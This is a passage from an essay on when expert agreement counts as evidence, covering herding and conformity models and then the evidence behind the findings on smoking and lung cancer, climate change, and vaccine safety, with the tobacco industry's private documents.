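With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. Adding 900 similar experts raises it only to 4.98, and it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 5, however many are added. Halving the correlation to 0.1 raises the effective number for the original 100 experts to about 9. The formula applies strictly to averages of numerical estimates and is only a rough guide for yes-or-no verdicts.

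The correlation in the formula is between errors, not opinions. A hundred careful surveyors measuring the same field will get almost identical answers because they are all close to the truth, but their small remaining errors may be unrelated. So a critic cannot infer a high ρ from agreement alone. He has to identify something that would push the experts' errors in the same direction, such as a shared instrument, dataset or confounding factor. Fisher did this when he said that every smoking survey was open to the same genetic explanation. Wegman's map of co-authors did not identify a shared source of error, although his point about reused tree-ring data was a step towards it.

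### What a successful charge removes

If a herding charge fully succeeds, the experts' agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the odds of the claim. Someone who put those odds at 1 to 4 before hearing about the experts should return to 1 to 4. The agreement would count against the claim only if the ratio were below 1, meaning that experts would be more likely to agree if the claim were false than if it were true. Critics of the three findings seldom tried to show that.

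They might reply that a field with good evidence would not need to bully anyone, so bullying suggests that the evidence is poor. The hostility that Booker described does raise the odds against a claim, but only slightly, because it would also fit a field with excellent evidence.

Suppose a trial of the drug, whose result does not depend on the cascade, gives a result 20 times as likely if the drug works as if it does not. The cascade's odds of 3.05 to 1 become about 61 to 1, a probability of 98 percent. If a critic then persuades everyone that the doctors' agreement was worthless, the trial alone still gives odds of 20 to 1, a probability of 95 percent, which is only three percentage points lower.

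The multiplication is valid only if the trial's errors are unrelated to whatever drove the doctors' choices. If the same enthusiasts ran the trial and discarded unfavorable cases, the ratio of 20 is too high. Only the historical record can show whether the older findings had lines of evidence that were separate in this sense.

### Pressure and rewards

Conformity pressure needs a different model, in which scientists see one another's data but also want to fit in. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) simulates groups of ten scientists choosing between two treatments, with success rates of 50 and 55 percent. In each round, every scientist tries her chosen treatment five times, shares the results with her neighbors in a network, and correctly updates her beliefs on all the results she sees. She then scores each treatment by starting with its expected success rate,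 adding *k* for each neighbor who used it in the last round, and subtracting *k* for each neighbor who used the other one. She chooses the treatment with the higher score.

When pressure was negligible (*k* = 0.0005), the whole group ended up using the better treatment in 96 percent of runs. At *k* = 0.1, it did so in only 55 percent, and in 44 percent everyone used the worse one. So if a group agreed on a treatment, the odds that it was the better one were about 24 to 1 under negligible pressure and 5 to 4 under heavy pressure. A *k* of 0.1 is heavy because one extra neighbor on one side shifts the comparison by 0.2, four times the real difference between the treatments. With more than two treatments and *k* at 0.5, groups did no better than random choice. They found the best of three 34 percent of the time and the best of five 19 percent. Without pressure, they found the best of five more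 than 88 percent of the time.

The harm was smaller when one treatment was much better than the other. The shape of the network also mattered. At *k* = 0.1, scientists arranged in a ring, with two neighbors each, all chose the better treatment in 87 percent of runs. When one central colleague was connected to everyone in the ring, the figure fell to 57 percent.

At *k* = 1, all ten scientists acted alike in 99 percent of runs, but they also all believed the same thing in only about 16 percent of runs. So when pressure produces the agreement, private opinions should differ from public ones, and an anonymous survey might reveal the difference.

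Weatherall and O'Connor caution that the model shows how conformity could damage a science, not how often it does. They also discuss earlier work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which following the majority often helps. The scientists in his model receive evidence only once and can share opinions but not data, so copying is their only way to pool what they know. Social influence doesn't always produce agreement. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall 2017) models scientists who share their evidence but give less credence to results from colleagues with different beliefs, and finds that the group can split permanently. The paper's example is the long dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics.

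Experts sometimes gain money or reputation by giving one particular answer, as critics allege happens in climate science. *Moral Inversion* (Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk, 2026) adds a reward of this kind to a cascade model, in which people with private evidence take turns publicly endorsing one of two accounts. Each person gains 1 for endorsing the correct account and a fixed amount *v* for endorsing the favored one, whether or not it is correct. Everyone knows *v* and allows for it.

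In their simplest example, the two accounts start out equally likely and the strongest private evidence favors one by 3:1. Raising *v* from 0 to 0.25, which makes the reward worth a quarter as much as being right, doubles the chance of a consensus on the rewarded account when it is false, from 25 to 50 percent. The probability that such a consensus is correct falls from 75 to 64 percent (odds of 9:5), so agreement is still some evidence. Their formulas also imply that a consensus on the unrewarded account becomes stronger evidence, with the odds in its favor rising from 3:1 to 5:1, because people gave up the reward to endorse it.

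The result assumes that public opinion approaches the point of a cascade gradually and never jumps past it, which holds if strong private evidence is rarer than weak. Without that assumption, a larger reward can make consensus more reliable. This happens when people discount each endorsement of the favored account so heavily that one can no longer start a cascade, so later people keep using their own evidence. In the paper's example, reliability rises only from 85.7 to 86.3 percent. Gradwohl and colleagues also prove that the ordinary result returns if the reward increases enough.

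The assumption that everyone knows the reward is less realistic, because laypeople rarely know how much a scientist gains by agreeing with her field. They will trust a consensus too much if they underestimate the reward, and too little if a critic has persuaded them to overestimate it.

### Followers who judge their sources

Philosophers disagree about whether a follower's agreement adds any evidence. Alvin Goldman argued that it adds none if the follower would have believed the first expert whether or not the expert was right. In the terms used above, the follower agrees with probability 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1. For example, disciples who would believe anything their guru taught add no evidence for his teaching, however many of them there are.

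David Coady and Jennifer Lackey replied that few experts follow so blindly. A doctor who adopts a colleague's view may have good reason to trust that colleague, and would have noticed if the view conflicted with what she sees in her own patients. If she goes along 90 percent of the time when her colleague is right and 60 percent when he is wrong, her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

Both sides seem right about the cases they have in mind. Goldman's argument holds for experts who follow others blindly, but showing that experts rely on one another does not show that they do so blindly. The reply also has a limit. If twenty followers all trust a colleague because of the same reputation, they are reusing the same evidence, so their agreement would not multiply the odds by 1.5 twenty times.

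Boaz Miller asked when knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus. He proposed that the experts should share standards of evidence, so that they agree on the same thing. Their evidence should appear to come from a variety of methods, and they should be socially diverse, which makes it less likely that a common prejudice or interest explains their agreement. Nobody can look up ρ for a whole science, but an outsider can at least begin to check these conditions.

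### Why a few dissenters can help

Dellsén argues that, for a layperson, a consensus with a few dissenters is often stronger evidence that a theory is true than complete agreement, because one would expect complete agreement if experts had simply adopted the majority view.

In Dellsén's example, a layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the rest simply follow the majority. Otherwise, each of the other 49 judges independently and is right 90 percent of the time. If the theory is true, the chance that all 49 independent judges accept it is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6 percent. The chance that exactly 44 do is about 18 percent. Unanimity is therefore surprising among independent experts, and it should make the layperson much more suspicious of groupthink. In this example, support for the theory peaks when 95 of the 100 experts accept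 it, and complete agreement gives only about as much support as agreement among 86.

Dellsén applies this argument to climate change, citing a review in which 97.1 percent of the abstracts that took a position endorsed human-caused warming. He thinks this is plausibly stronger evidence than 100 percent would have been. The argument works best if groupthink produces near-total agreement, but a field could put heavy pressure on its members and still have a few stubborn dissenters. Dellsén allows for this by proving that a consensus with some dissent is stronger evidence than unanimity if it favors independent judgment over groupthink by more than unanimity does, setting aside the tiny chance that independent experts would agree on a falsehood. The dissenters are therefore evidence against the idea that climate scientists all followed the majority, but we can't tell from their presence whether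 pressure reduced a larger minority to 3 percent.

He also limits the argument to questions on which experts might plausibly be wrong and the layperson has little other evidence. For example, a geologist who thought the Earth was flat would not make it any more certain that the Earth is round.

### The case for distrusting appeals to consensus

In Skeptic's *Who Should You Trust?*, the political scientist Anthony Fowler begins with the old claim that four out of five dentists recommend sugarless gum. The dentists attended similar lectures and talk to one another, and most may never have read a study of gum. A dentist with doubts might keep quiet at a convention for fear of mockery. Fowler thinks the recommendation is probably correct, but says we learn little from how many dentists make it.

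His best example is diet soda. Dozens of studies have found higher rates of obesity, diabetes and heart attacks among people who drink it. But people may switch to it because they are already overweight or diabetic, and people with a sweet tooth may both drink it and eat more dessert. As with the smoking surveys that Fisher criticized, repeating the comparison does not remove the flaw, so a whole field could be wrong without anyone being dishonest or afraid.

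Fowler is also right that surveys of experts leave out a good deal. He cites one in which 82 percent of earth scientists, and 97 percent of those who published mainly on climate, called human activity a significant factor in changing global temperatures. The higher figure might reflect what people learn by studying the climate closely, or journals might keep doubters out, and we can't tell which from the survey alone. The survey also didn't measure how sure the scientists were, so someone only 51 percent sure might have answered yes. Fowler also argues that the 82 percent could hardly all be very certain, since their colleagues had largely the same information and did not agree. This argument is weaker, because a geologist may have access to the climate literature without having read much of it.

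He suggests asking how easily scientists could report only favorable results, and whether a journal would have published the opposite finding. These are good questions because they test whether the agreement would have appeared even if the claim were false. His broader rule, that science is less reliable the more it matters for policy, is harder to accept. Political stakes tempt researchers to bend results, but they also give opponents a reason, and sometimes the money, to search for mistakes.

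Fowler warns against nihilism and cites evolution as an example of a politicized subject on which scientists are almost surely right. He says people should believe in it because the evidence is strong, not because scientists agree. That is sound advice for anyone able to weigh the evidence. Most people cannot weigh all of it, but they can often find out whether it came from several methods or only one, and whether anyone who wanted the theory to fail had tried to disprove it.

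## Observations by separate teams with different methods

Fisher dismissed nineteen surveys of smokers because the same flaw might affect them all, so a twentieth survey would not have answered him. Evidence likely to go wrong for different reasons would have been a better reply. For example, patients who misremember their habits can bias a hospital survey but not an experiment on mice. To judge how far the three findings depended on agreement alone, we need to know which errors each kind of evidence was open to, and whether any one error could explain them all.

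### The hospital surveys

Most early smoking studies were case-control studies, which compare the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) reported on 709 lung cancer cases they had collected from twenty London hospitals between April 1948 and October 1949. Four almoners (hospital social workers) interviewed the patients and, for each one, a patient of the same sex and similar age who did not have cancer.

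Of the 649 men with lung cancer, only 2 had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer. The odds of having smoked were therefore about 14 times as high in the cancer group, but this estimate is imprecise because that group included only two nonsmokers. The amounts smoked are firmer evidence. Among smokers, 26 percent of those with lung cancer had smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 percent of those without it.

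Misdiagnosed patients gave Doll and Hill a way to check for interviewer bias. The almoners who did the interviews nearly always knew which patients had been diagnosed with lung cancer, and an almoner who already blamed cigarettes might have pressed those patients harder about their smoking, with the kind of zeal that Little alleged. However, 209 patients whom the almoners believed had lung cancer turned out not to have it. If the almoners' beliefs had inflated the answers, these patients should also have looked like heavy smokers. Only 16 of them (8 percent) smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 174 (25 percent) of the 709 real cases. After allowing for age and sex, Doll and Hill found that the misdiagnosed patients had smoked about as much as other patients without lung cancer.

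They made similar checks for other errors. Patients with chest diseases might have exaggerated their smoking, but those with respiratory diseases other than lung cancer reported ordinary smoking habits. The comparison patients might have been unusually light smokers, but smoking habits were much the same across five groups of patients with other diseases. We now know that smoking causes many of those diseases too, so comparing lung cancer patients with other hospital patients probably made the link look weaker than it was.

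In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found that 1.3 percent of 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with an estimated 14.6 percent of other male patients of the same ages. Their paper came out in 1950, after the London team had collected its cases, so the London team did not copy its figures from it. But smaller studies in Germany and elsewhere had already suggested a link, so both teams had expectations when they started. By 1964, all 29 case-control studies of smoking and lung cancer had found a link.

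### Following smokers forward

In a prospective study, researchers record people's habits before anyone falls ill, so illness cannot distort anyone's memory of smoking. Doll and Hill wrote to British doctors about their smoking in 1951 and then tracked their deaths. In their 1956 report, the yearly death rate from lung cancer per 1,000 men aged 35 and over was 0.07 for non-smokers, 0.47 for the lightest smokers, 0.86 for the middle group and 1.66 for the heaviest, about 24 times the non-smokers' rate.

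Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society followed 187,783 American men for 44 months. Poole's *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* gives their figures as 104 lung cancer deaths a year per 100,000 smokers and 10 per 100,000 non-smokers. By 1964, seven prospective studies had reported similar ratios.

Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, objected that the people in such studies were not typical. If the smokers who joined were sicker than smokers in general, or the non-smokers who joined were healthier than other non-smokers, the smokers in the study would die faster even if cigarettes were harmless. In *Smoking and lung cancer*, their 1959 review of the evidence, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues answered that such a gap should shrink over time. People who are already ill when a study begins tend to die in its early years, so the later deaths come increasingly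 from people who were well at the start. According to Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, the link was in fact stronger in the later part of the study than in the early part. Among US government life insurance policyholders, smokers' death rate from lung cancer also rose from 9.9 times that of non-smokers after three years to 12 times after six.

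This is a good answer if the difference between the groups was temporary. But Berkson also suggested that people who avoid smoking might be "biologically self-protective". If they have tougher constitutions throughout their lives, the gap need not shrink. This version of his objection repeats Fisher's argument about a hidden trait and needs a different reply.

### How strong a hidden trait would have to be

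Cornfield and colleagues supplied one by working out how common such a trait would have to be. Suppose smoking does nothing, and a trait that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *k* explains the whole difference. A fraction *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller fraction *p*₀ of non-smokers carry it. If people without the trait have a risk of 1 unit, the average risk is 1 + *p*₁(*k* − 1) among smokers and 1 + *p*₀(*k* − 1) among non-smokers. The ratio that researchers observe is

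*R* = [1 + *p*₁(*k* − 1)] / [1 + *p*₀(*k* − 1)]

The 1s on the top and bottom stand for the risk that everyone has, and they pull the ratio towards 1. *R* is therefore always smaller than *p*₁/*p*₀, however large *k* is. If smokers have nine times the risk, the trait must be more than nine times as common among them.

If 5 percent of non-smokers and 45 percent of smokers carry the trait, it is nine times as common among smokers. If it multiplies risk by 20, smokers' average risk is 9.55 times that of people without the trait and non-smokers' is 1.95 times, a ratio of only 4.9. Even a trait that multiplies risk by 100 gives a ratio of 7.7. The ratio would reach nine if 90 percent of smokers and still 5 percent of non-smokers carried the trait, and it multiplied risk by about 19. If more than one in nine non-smokers carried the trait, it could not produce a ratio of nine, because more than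 100 percent of smokers would have to carry it.

*Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) tightened the earlier bound by considering both links together. It showed that a hidden trait can produce a risk ratio of at most *ab*/(*a* + *b* − 1), where *a* measures how strongly the trait is linked to smoking and *b* how strongly it is linked to the disease. If the two links are equally strong, each has to be about 17.5 to produce a ninefold risk.

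Fisher had a gene in mind, and people carry two copies of most genes, which allows three combinations rather than just presence or absence. Ding and VanderWeele (2014), in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*, show that his idea still fails with three combinations. For the gene to explain the ratio of 10.7 in Hammond and Horn's study, either the odds of smoking or the risk of lung cancer would have to vary at least 41-fold between the combinations, and the other at least 10.7-fold.

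No one had found a trait like that. Abraham Lilienfeld, one of Cornfield's co-authors, compared the personalities of smokers and non-smokers. The neurotic trait most strongly linked to smoking was a very frequent urge to smash things for no good reason. Eighteen of 903 smokers reported it, compared with 7 of 903 non-smokers, a ratio of 2.6. Schield, who has compiled an online guide to Cornfield's work, says Fisher never replied to the calculation.

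The bound does not rule out such a trait. But a defender of Fisher's idea would also have to explain why the trait became more common as people smoked more, and why lung cancer increased. In England and Wales, recorded lung cancer deaths rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis may explain part of the increase, but a population's genes do not change much in 25 years.

### Where the bound is weak

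Smokers in Hammond and Horn's study were only 1.7 times as likely as non-smokers to die of coronary heart disease. By Cornfield's bound, a trait could explain that ratio only if it were at least 1.7 times as common among smokers. Bad temper was 2.6 times as common, so the bound could not rule it out. Poole argues that absolute differences would have been a better test. Bad temper was only 1.2 percentage points more common among smokers, while their risk of dying of heart disease during the study was 1.3 points higher, and a trait cannot produce a gap in deaths larger than the gap in its own frequency. Ding and VanderWeele reply, correctly, that chance could account for such a small margin. But if chance accounted for only that margin, practically every bad-tempered man would have had to die of heart disease within 44 months for temper to explain the rest.

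Berkson also found it "quite incredible" that smoking should cause as many diseases as the prospective studies suggested. He thought a link with nearly everything pointed to a fault in the studies. Poole credits him with seeing clearly that either something was seriously wrong with the studies or smoking caused many diseases. The second turned out to be true. Cornfield's group, by contrast, stressed how specific the link was to lung cancer and was slower to recognize that smoking damaged the heart.

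According to *Skepticism, statistical methods, and the cigarette* (2004), a substantial number of senior statisticians and epidemiologists in the 1950s expressed doubts about the quality of the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, partly because they wanted better methods in medicine. Their doubts make it harder to believe that the profession simply followed Doll and Hill.

### Tissue and animals

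Pathologists who examined the airways of dead men rarely found precancerous cell changes in non-smokers. The changes were more common in smokers, and were more frequent and more severe in men who had smoked more. This evidence does not depend on the diagnosis of lung cancer, since the changes also appeared in men who had died of other causes. But the smokers had chosen to smoke, so a hidden trait could still have caused both the habit and the damage.

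Animal experiments avoid that problem because the experimenter, not a desire to smoke, determines which animals get the tar. But the painted mice developed skin cancer, and by 1964 the inhalation experiments that Little preferred had still not clearly produced the usual human form of lung cancer.

The hidden trait was therefore the one error that could affect all the human evidence, and the animal evidence was too weak to rule it out alone. Much of the case depended on Cornfield's calculation. To explain all the evidence without blaming cigarettes, a critic had to assume an undiscovered trait of extraordinary strength, a separate cause for the rise in deaths, and a coincidence by which tobacco tar causes cancer in mice but not in people. Zwahlen notes that Cornfield's team could not refute every objection. They instead discussed, in effect, the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence.

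### Five measurements of a changing climate

The climate evidence comes from instruments that have little in common. None of the measurements below uses tree rings, so the dispute over Mann's graph does not affect them.

| Evidence | Value | Main possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometers on land and at sea | 2015–2024 averaged about 1.24°C above 1850–1900 | Towns growing around weather stations; changes in how ships measured the sea |
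| Satellite readings of microwaves from the lower atmosphere | Warming of roughly 0.15 to 0.2°C per decade since 1979 | Drifting orbits; ageing sensors |
| Ocean probes and floats | About 396 zettajoules of heat gained from 1971 to 2018, some 600 times the energy people now use in a year | Few early readings in remote seas; faulty probes |
| Carbon dioxide in air samples | About 425 parts per million, up from 280 before industry, with a falling share of carbon-13 | Other sources of light carbon, such as cleared forests |
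| Satellite readings of the air 25 to 50 km up | Cooling of about 2°C from 1986 to 2022 | Ozone loss; joining records from different satellites |

The spread of concrete and asphalt can make a city thermometer read too high, but it cannot warm the ocean a kilometre down. A satellite that loses height can give a false temperature trend without affecting a thermometer in a field. Ocean measurements also show that the sea has been gaining heat, which counts against the idea that the air has warmed because the sea released stored heat.

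The first three measurements show that the planet is warming but not why. Carbon isotopes, which are forms of carbon with different weights, help to identify where the extra carbon dioxide came from. Plants absorb carbon-12 more readily than the heavier carbon-13, so coal and oil, which formed from ancient plants and other living things, contain relatively little carbon-13. Burning them lowers the share of carbon-13 in the air. Clearing forests does too, but wood from living trees contains radioactive carbon-14, which has decayed in fossil fuels. The dilution of carbon-14 in the air therefore points to fossil fuels. Volcanoes are a poor alternative explanation, partly because their carbon dioxide contains too much carbon-13 and partly because the air is losing oxygen, which burning uses up.

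Temperatures in the upper atmosphere help distinguish warming caused by carbon dioxide from warming caused by the sun. A brighter sun would warm the air at all levels. Extra carbon dioxide traps heat near the ground, but high up, where the air is thin, it radiates more heat to space and cools its surroundings. The lower atmosphere has warmed while the upper atmosphere has cooled, as expected from extra carbon dioxide. Loss of ozone, which absorbs sunlight, explains part of the cooling above but not the warming below. Direct satellite measurements since 1978 show no increase in the sun's output that could explain that warming either.

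Lindzen's complaint about one-sided corrections is somewhat relevant to the satellite record. In the 1990s, an early version of the record showed almost no warming. In 1998, Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel pointed out that air resistance was slowly lowering the satellites, which produced a false cooling trend. Correcting this brought the readings closer to the climate models, as Lindzen would have predicted, but the correction was based on a drop in altitude that anyone can check. Two leading research groups still get noticeably different trends from much the same satellite readings, though both trends are upward.

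It is hard to think of one measurement error that could produce all five results. But the researchers mostly rely on climate models to work out how much of the warming people have caused, and many of those models share computer code and assumptions about clouds. A 2025 assessment by Piers Forster and colleagues attributed 1.22°C of the 1.24°C of warming to people, with a likely range of 1.0 to 1.5°C. An error common to the models could make that range too narrow, but it could not have made the upper atmosphere cool.

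### Vaccines in Denmark and elsewhere

Denmark gives every resident a number that links vaccination records to hospital diagnoses. Researchers can therefore study nearly every child in the country without relying on parents' memories. Kreesten Madsen and colleagues used these records in 2002 to follow 537,303 children born from 1991 to 1998, of whom 82 percent had received MMR. Vaccinated children had 0.92 times the risk of autism of unvaccinated children. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.68 to 1.24.

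In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues reported on 657,461 children born in Denmark from 1999 to 2010, of whom 6,517 had an autism diagnosis. Children who received the MMR vaccine were diagnosed at 0.93 times the rate of those who did not (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). The study also found no increase among vaccinated children with an autistic sibling, who might have been especially vulnerable. An earlier Danish study of 467,450 children compared vaccines with and without thimerosal and found a rate ratio for autism of 0.85 (0.60 to 1.20).

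These studies are less independent than they look, because they use the same national records and Hviid worked on all three. Critics also point out that Poul Thorsen, a co-author of the 2002 paper, was later charged in the United States with stealing research money. The charges have no obvious connection to the paper's result, and anyone who prefers to discard it can still use the larger 2019 paper.

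Evidence from other countries better addresses the suspicion of a Danish error. In Britain, Liam Smeeth and colleagues started from diagnoses rather than vaccinations, comparing 1,294 children who had autism or a related disorder with 4,469 others. Their 2004 estimate of the ratio for MMR was 0.86 (0.68 to 1.09). In the United States, Anjali Jain and colleagues used insurance claims for 95,727 children with older siblings. Among those whose older sibling was autistic, the ratio for one dose of MMR by the age of two was 0.76 (0.49 to 1.18).

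Jain's study also found a bias that could affect all the other studies. Only 73 percent of the children with an autistic older sibling had received MMR by the age of two, compared with 84 percent of the rest. If parents who have reason to worry about autism avoid the vaccine, the unvaccinated group will contain more children who were likely to develop autism anyway, which will make the vaccine look safer than it is.

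Cornfield's reasoning shows how much harm such a bias could hide. Suppose MMR doubled the risk of autism but a hidden trait lowered the observed ratio to 0.93. The trait would have to be more than 2/0.93, or about 2.15, times as common among unvaccinated children and also greatly raise the risk of autism, which is unlikely, especially in several countries at once. But to hide a 10 percent increase, the trait would only have to be about 1.2 times as common, which is quite possible.

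Chance also limits what a study can rule out. The confidence interval in Hviid's 2019 study extends to a 2 percent increase in risk. About 1 percent of the children in the study were diagnosed with autism, so an increase of that size would mean one extra case for every 5,000 children vaccinated. A larger study could lower the 2 percent figure but never bring it to zero, so the CDC's complaint that studies have not ruled out a link would apply to studies of any size.

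### The dispute over aluminium

MMR contains no aluminium, but several other infant vaccines contain small amounts of aluminium salts to strengthen the immune response. In July 2025 Niklas Andersson, Hviid and colleagues published a study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* of 1,224,176 Danish children born from 1997 to 2018. Because the vaccination schedule changed, the children had received different amounts of aluminium by age two. The researchers tested whether higher amounts were associated with a higher risk of any of 50 conditions. For each extra milligram, the hazard ratio was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.02) for autoimmune diseases, 0.99 (0.98 to 1.01) for allergic ones and 0.93 (0.90 to 0.97) for disorders such as autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

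In August, Kennedy called on the journal to retract the paper, which he described as propaganda for the drug industry. Christine Laine, the editor, refused. She said retraction was for scientific misconduct or serious errors that invalidate a paper's findings, and that neither had occurred.

Some of the criticisms were valid. Nearly all the children had received some aluminium, so the researchers were mostly comparing larger doses with smaller ones. This method would probably miss any harm that came entirely from the first dose. The main analysis also stopped at age five, before many children with autism are diagnosed, although the results were similar when the researchers extended it to age eight. Danish privacy law protects the individual records, so critics could not simply download them and rerun the analysis.

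Kennedy also cited a raised estimate for Asperger's syndrome among children born in certain years. The study covered 50 conditions and several subgroups, so this is weak evidence for the same reason that Hooker's result was.

The most interesting problem is the ratio of 0.93 for autism and similar disorders, whose interval lies entirely below 1. This is more likely to reflect differences between children who miss vaccines and other children that the researchers could not fully measure than a protective effect of aluminium, which almost nobody believes in. If so, the study contains a bias of at least a few percent, which could hide a harm of similar size. The researchers claimed only that the results were incompatible with moderate or large increases for most of the conditions, and said that small effects remained possible, especially for rare ones. These problems justify reading the paper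 cautiously, but not retracting it.

### When separate teams make the same mistake

Research on hormone treatment after menopause shows how badly a shared flaw can mislead a field. By the early 1990s, many separate teams had found less heart disease among women who took hormones. A 1991 review by Meir Stampfer and Graham Colditz estimated their risk at 0.56 times that of other women. The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, randomly assigned 16,608 women to take either a common combination of hormones or a placebo. In 2002 it reported that the women taking hormones had 1.29 times the placebo group's risk of heart disease.

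Age may explain part of the difference, since many women in the trial started treatment years after menopause. But women who chose hormones also tended to be richer and healthier and to see doctors more often. By Cornfield's reasoning, a trait that raises the risk of heart disease would only have to be about 1.8 times as common among women who did not take hormones to make a useless treatment look as good as the review suggested. Poverty or poor health could easily be that much more common among those women.

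Doll (2002), in *Proof of Causality*, accepts that studies of this kind, like laboratory experiments on animals, may never prove causation in strict logic. He thinks they can sometimes prove it beyond reasonable doubt, the standard of a criminal court. The hormone studies did not meet that standard, because an ordinary difference between the two groups of women could explain their result. A ninefold risk of lung cancer is much harder to explain that way.

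## Tests vetted, run or paid for by doubters

Using different methods guards against a shared error in the data, but a critic can still suspect that everyone who interpreted the data wanted the same answer. That is harder to believe when some of the people who agree stood to lose money or reputation from that answer, such as cigarette company employees who concluded that cigarettes kill.

Suppose a company chemist has a 40 percent chance of telling his managers that smoking causes lung cancer if it does, and a 2 percent chance if it does not. His admission then has a likelihood ratio of 20. The same statement from a campaigner has a ratio of only 1.5 if she has a 99 percent chance of making it when it is true and a 66 percent chance when it is false. A denial from the chemist would count only slightly against the claim, with a ratio of 0.60/0.98, or about 0.6, because he would probably deny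 it either way.

These invented figures are for a chemist who can judge the evidence. A doubter who lacks the skill, or never looks closely, may come to agree for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true, and his agreement is then weak evidence for it.

### The committee of 1964

In July 1962 Surgeon General Luther Terry met representatives of medical societies, health charities, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette companies' trade association. They listed more than 150 scientists and doctors who might review the evidence on smoking. Over the next month any of the organisations could strike any name without giving a reason, and they took particular care to remove people who had taken a public position. Terry chose ten men from those who remained.

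Donald Shopland, who joined the committee's staff straight from high school, told the Cancer History Project (2024) that two industry representatives had also helped write the selection criteria. He said the rule against public positions excluded practically everyone who had done research on smoking. The foreword to *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024), a history he wrote with a former committee member and others, describes this lack of expertise as intentional.

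Several of the ten also had a personal reason to hope that cigarettes were harmless. Eugene Guthrie, who took over as staff director partway through, recalled in an interview for the LBJ Presidential Library (1990) that three of them practically chain-smoked. The Harvard chemist Louis Fieser, a heavy smoker, kept smoking after he signed the report and had an operation for lung cancer in 1965.

The committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and that its effect far outweighs all other factors. According to Guthrie, the report included only unanimous conclusions. The members would not call nicotine addictive, because the World Health Organization's criteria at the time classed smoking as a habit. They also found more deaths from coronary disease among male smokers but declined to say smoking was the cause. They were too cautious on both points, but people who just wanted to condemn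 cigarettes would probably have gone further.

The unanimity rule could itself have produced conformity, since a lone holdout would have faced nine colleagues. Guthrie said that when he saw a stand-off coming, he tried to resolve it, usually through other people. The cancer chapter caused the most trouble. Shopland thought Walter Burdette, the surgeon and geneticist in charge of it, put too much emphasis on inherited and constitutional factors, the kind of explanation Fisher had favored. By late summer 1963 the chapter was in disarray, and Leonard Schuman, an epidemiologist, took 30 days off work to rewrite it around the studies of smokers. Shopland describes this as a rescue, though someone who shared Fisher's doubts might call it the defeat of the one member who took them seriously. Burdette signed the final version, although the rule would have allowed him to block it.

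The members knew what the authorities thought when they started. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a historical study, counts two earlier statements from the Surgeon General and at least two from groups of scientists blaming cigarettes for lung cancer. When Terry proposed the committee, he cited a shift in medical opinion against smoking as one reason. But the committee was willing to defy his agency. According to LeMaistre and colleagues, the members threatened to resign together at a press conference when officials abruptly shortened the timetable in May 1963.

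The selection process makes it hard to argue that zealots packed the committee. It is weaker evidence that the studies were sound, because the members did no research of their own and relied on the literature described in the previous section. The process also excluded the most capable doubters along with the most capable believers. Berkson was as ineligible as Cornfield or Hammond because he had attacked the studies publicly, and nobody on the committee had spent years looking for flaws in this evidence.

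The tobacco industry had helped to choose the panel, but it did not accept the panel's findings. Later that year, a director of Philip Morris said the company did not accept that tobacco contained harmful agents.

### What company scientists wrote privately

Some of the industry's own scientists had accepted the evidence years earlier. In February 1953, Claude Teague surveyed the research for R.J. Reynolds and concluded that clinical studies "tend to confirm" a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. The historian Allan Brandt quoted the survey when he testified for the US government in its lawsuit against the cigarette companies. Teague had read much the same papers as everyone else, so his survey added the judgment of a reluctant reader but no new data.

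In 1956 his colleague Alan Rodgman isolated several cancer-causing compounds from the smoke of ordinary Camel cigarettes, including benzpyrene, a potent carcinogen. Earlier chemists had identified these compounds in smoke by the ultraviolet light they absorbed, and critics said this was not conclusive. Rodgman wrote that his results disposed of the main criticism, and that the company needed a way to remove nearly all of these compounds. By 1959 the laboratory had identified about thirty compounds in the same family, eight of which caused skin cancer in mice.

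The most useful document is a 1958 report by H. R. Bentley, D. G. I. Felton and W. W. Reid, British American Tobacco scientists who toured the United States and Canada from 17 April to 12 May. They visited Philip Morris, American Tobacco, Liggett and several research institutions. *Tobacco Explained...The truth about the tobacco industry...in its own words* (Bates and Rowell, 2004) quotes their finding that everyone they met, except the Yale pathologist Harry Greene, believed that smoking causes lung cancer.

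The visitors defined a cause as any chain of events that ends in lung cancer and has smoking as an "indispensable link". This definition is loose enough to cover smoke that only made the lungs vulnerable to something else. But it excludes Fisher's explanation that a gene causes both the habit and the disease, because smoking would then not be a link in the chain. So the people they met were agreeing to more than a correlation between smoking and lung cancer.

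In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations, heavy pressure to conform left scientists acting alike while privately disagreeing. The cigarette companies showed the opposite of what a herding charge would predict. Their scientists privately accepted the link between smoking and cancer while the companies publicly denied it, which suggests that pressure made the consensus look weaker than it was.

Critics of the tobacco companies chose the famous quotations. Bates and Rowell, who worked for the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health, picked about 1,200 extracts from thousands of documents, and Brandt testified against the companies. Their collections would be less likely to include sincere private denials. An industry lawyer recalled that in 1953 many officials thought the charges would eventually prove false. The tobacco company Gallaher said in 1998 that a 1970 memo accepting the link between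 smoking and cancer was an initial reaction that it had later discounted.

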